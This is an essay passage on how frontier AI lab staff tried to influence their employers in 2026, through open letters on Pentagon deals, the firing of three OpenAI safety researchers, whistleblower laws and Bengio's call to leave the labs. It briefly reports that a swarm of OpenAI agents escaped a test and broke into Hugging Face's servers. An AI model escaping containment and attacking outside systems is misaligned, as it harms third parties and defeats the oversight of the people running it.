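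In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI used an open letter to try to correct a form of pluralistic ignorance, in which each person misjudges what colleagues would do. The US Department of War was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic had refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or weapons that kill without human oversight. The letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse as well, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The signers argued, in a passage quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, that the government was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the final count at almost a thousand signers.

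Knowing where the others stood did not prevent deals with the Pentagon. OpenAI made one within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, apparently on terms that Anthropic had rejected (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). In the spring, Google gave the Pentagon access to its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, even though hundreds of its employees had signed another letter against the deal. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind scientist, later described his attempt to stop the deal from inside the company in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.

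The companies made some concessions. OpenAI's Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. But by then customers had boycotted ChatGPT and a senior employee had resigned, so it is unknown how much the letter contributed. Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

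Employees had more success in 2018. Thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. In Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, current and former staff give several reasons why such protests have weakened. Layoffs have made people more cautious, AI may replace some of them, and Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. A Google DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had never heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it. The letter could not have shown those colleagues where others stood.

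### The letter their bosses signed

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* deals directly with the danger of losing control of AI. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signers argue that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

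The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) notes that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and that both companies officially endorsed the letter. The letter is therefore strong evidence that leaders and staff agree about the problem, but signing it took little courage. Because the signers asked the government to act, someone inclined to displace responsibility could sign and keep training the next model with a clear conscience.

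The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how small differences between people can decide whether a group acts. Suppose 100 engineers are each willing to refuse a project once enough others have refused. One will refuse alone, another needs to see one refusal, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first refusal sets off the next, and all 100 end up refusing. But if the engineer who needed one refusal needs two instead, the first engineer refuses and nobody follows. An observer would conclude that the other 99 don't care, even though this group is almost identical to the one in which everyone refused.

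A conditional pledge would avoid this problem. Each engineer in the second group could privately promise to refuse once 99 others had made the same promise. All 100 could then sign without any of them risking acting alone. The pledge would reduce both the volunteer's dilemma and the fear of pointless sacrifice. None of the three letters asked for such a promise.

The July letter's effect on the labs is hard to judge. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic delayed a training run four months after the letter. But according to Downes (2026), OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted the essay. OpenAI had disclosed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Amodei had also signed the letter, so it may have expressed a view he already held.

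### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face also preceded a dispute over the consequences of speaking up. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the incident independently. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact there, and Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired both, along with Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

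OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, violated clear policies and broken the company's trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It has not published the details.

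The three former employees dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, never in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She replies that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about a new model to the press and say the firings have made colleagues afraid to speak.

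Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets and still make vague accusations that frighten people, and employees who care about safety can break rules. The three and OpenAI each have an interest in their own version being believed.

Colleagues deciding whether to raise a concern are hardly better placed. Suppose an employee with $5 million in unvested stock thinks speaking up carries a 2% risk of dismissal, for an expected loss of $100,000. If the firings raise that guess to 10%, the expected loss becomes $500,000, even if OpenAI fired the three for reasons unrelated to safety. A company that wants its staff to speak up would therefore have to explain such dismissals in enough detail to show which conduct it was punishing.

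Earlier events could have shaped those guesses too. In 2024 OpenAI fired two other safety researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the company had earlier given him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, as thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune the same year that OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks faced a "chilling effect". Both men had left the company when they made these claims.

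### Legal protection

Whistleblower laws try to lower the cost of speaking by making retaliation illegal. Ordinary laws of this kind mostly protect people who report a crime or a broken regulation, but a lab can create a serious danger without breaking any law. Legislators have therefore begun to write rules for AI:

| | California | US Congress | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Whistleblower Directive, extended to the AI Act from August 2026 |
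| Who it covers | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors and job applicants, among others |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
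| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or the problem | Regulators, Congress, or people in the company | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases |

California's law is the most relevant to frontier labs, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there, but it covers few of the people who build the models. A safety tester would probably be covered, but a pretraining engineer, as Jacob Coxon was, probably would not. Someone who already feels that safety is another team's job could read the law as confirming this.

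California's list of people an employee can tell also omits journalists and outside evaluators, so the law would not protect an employee merely for speaking to someone who worked for METR.

The bill in Congress would go further by covering every employee and barring companies from making staff sign away their rights. If the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again. The European rules allow people to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, but they protect reports of lawbreaking, not of dangers the law permits. They may also be of little help to the many frontier lab employees who work in the United States.

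These measures target fear of retaliation. They don't change how responsible each person feels, and somebody still has to decide to speak up. No public evidence shows that a report under any of them has changed a lab's decision about a model, but such reports are usually confidential, so one could have had that effect without outsiders knowing.

### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, the day the three former OpenAI employees published their letter, Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to stop working for frontier labs. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who built on his work.

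Bengio begins with his own conduct and is more explicit about it than he was in 2023. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe". When ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much". This is the clearest statement by any prominent AI researcher that self-justification kept them at work. But Bengio was a university professor, not a lab employee, and the psychological terms he uses may have shaped how he remembers his past.

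He then asks readers to reflect honestly on whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity toward catastrophe. This resembles a hypocrisy experiment in which he makes the confession and hopes readers will see the same fault in themselves. He also argues against fatalism, quoting Coxon's remark to TIME that many lab staff accept the race as inevitable and think "the best thing they can do is put their head down". Bengio responds by repeating that each of them has a choice.

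The obvious reply is that his advice would remove the people most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The members who care most about an organization's decline are often the first to leave, so it loses the people whose objections might have reversed that decline. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 object to its plans. If 20 of them leave and the company replaces them from a pool in which one person in ten would object, the team will have 12 objectors. The company loses 20 experienced people for a while, but its leaders will win the next internal argument much more easily.

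Hirschman also thought that managers listen more to complaints from people who might leave. By that logic, a researcher who might resign has more influence than one who never will, and a group that resigns together and says what would bring it back has the most.

The strength of the reply also depends on who leaves. A lab has fewer people to build the next model if capabilities researchers quit, but if only safety researchers quit, it can build the model just as quickly and with less safety work. Bengio appeals to people who prioritize safety, and they are more common among safety researchers. He concedes there are "real reasons to continue", chiefly that insiders have more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. Employees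 opposed the Pentagon deals from inside and neither company refused, which gives his view some support.

Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he tells readers that LawZero lacks time "and people like you". His appeal therefore deserves the same skepticism as an employee's defense of an employer.

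No lab is known to have changed its plans because of Bengio's appeal, and the best-known resignations of 2026 came before it. In one of them, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, a move he explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). His example suggests that researchers can leave a lab without falling silent. But outside evaluators can see only what a lab agrees to show them, and the researchers OpenAI fired fear that it will use their dismissal to give METR much less access or to end the work.
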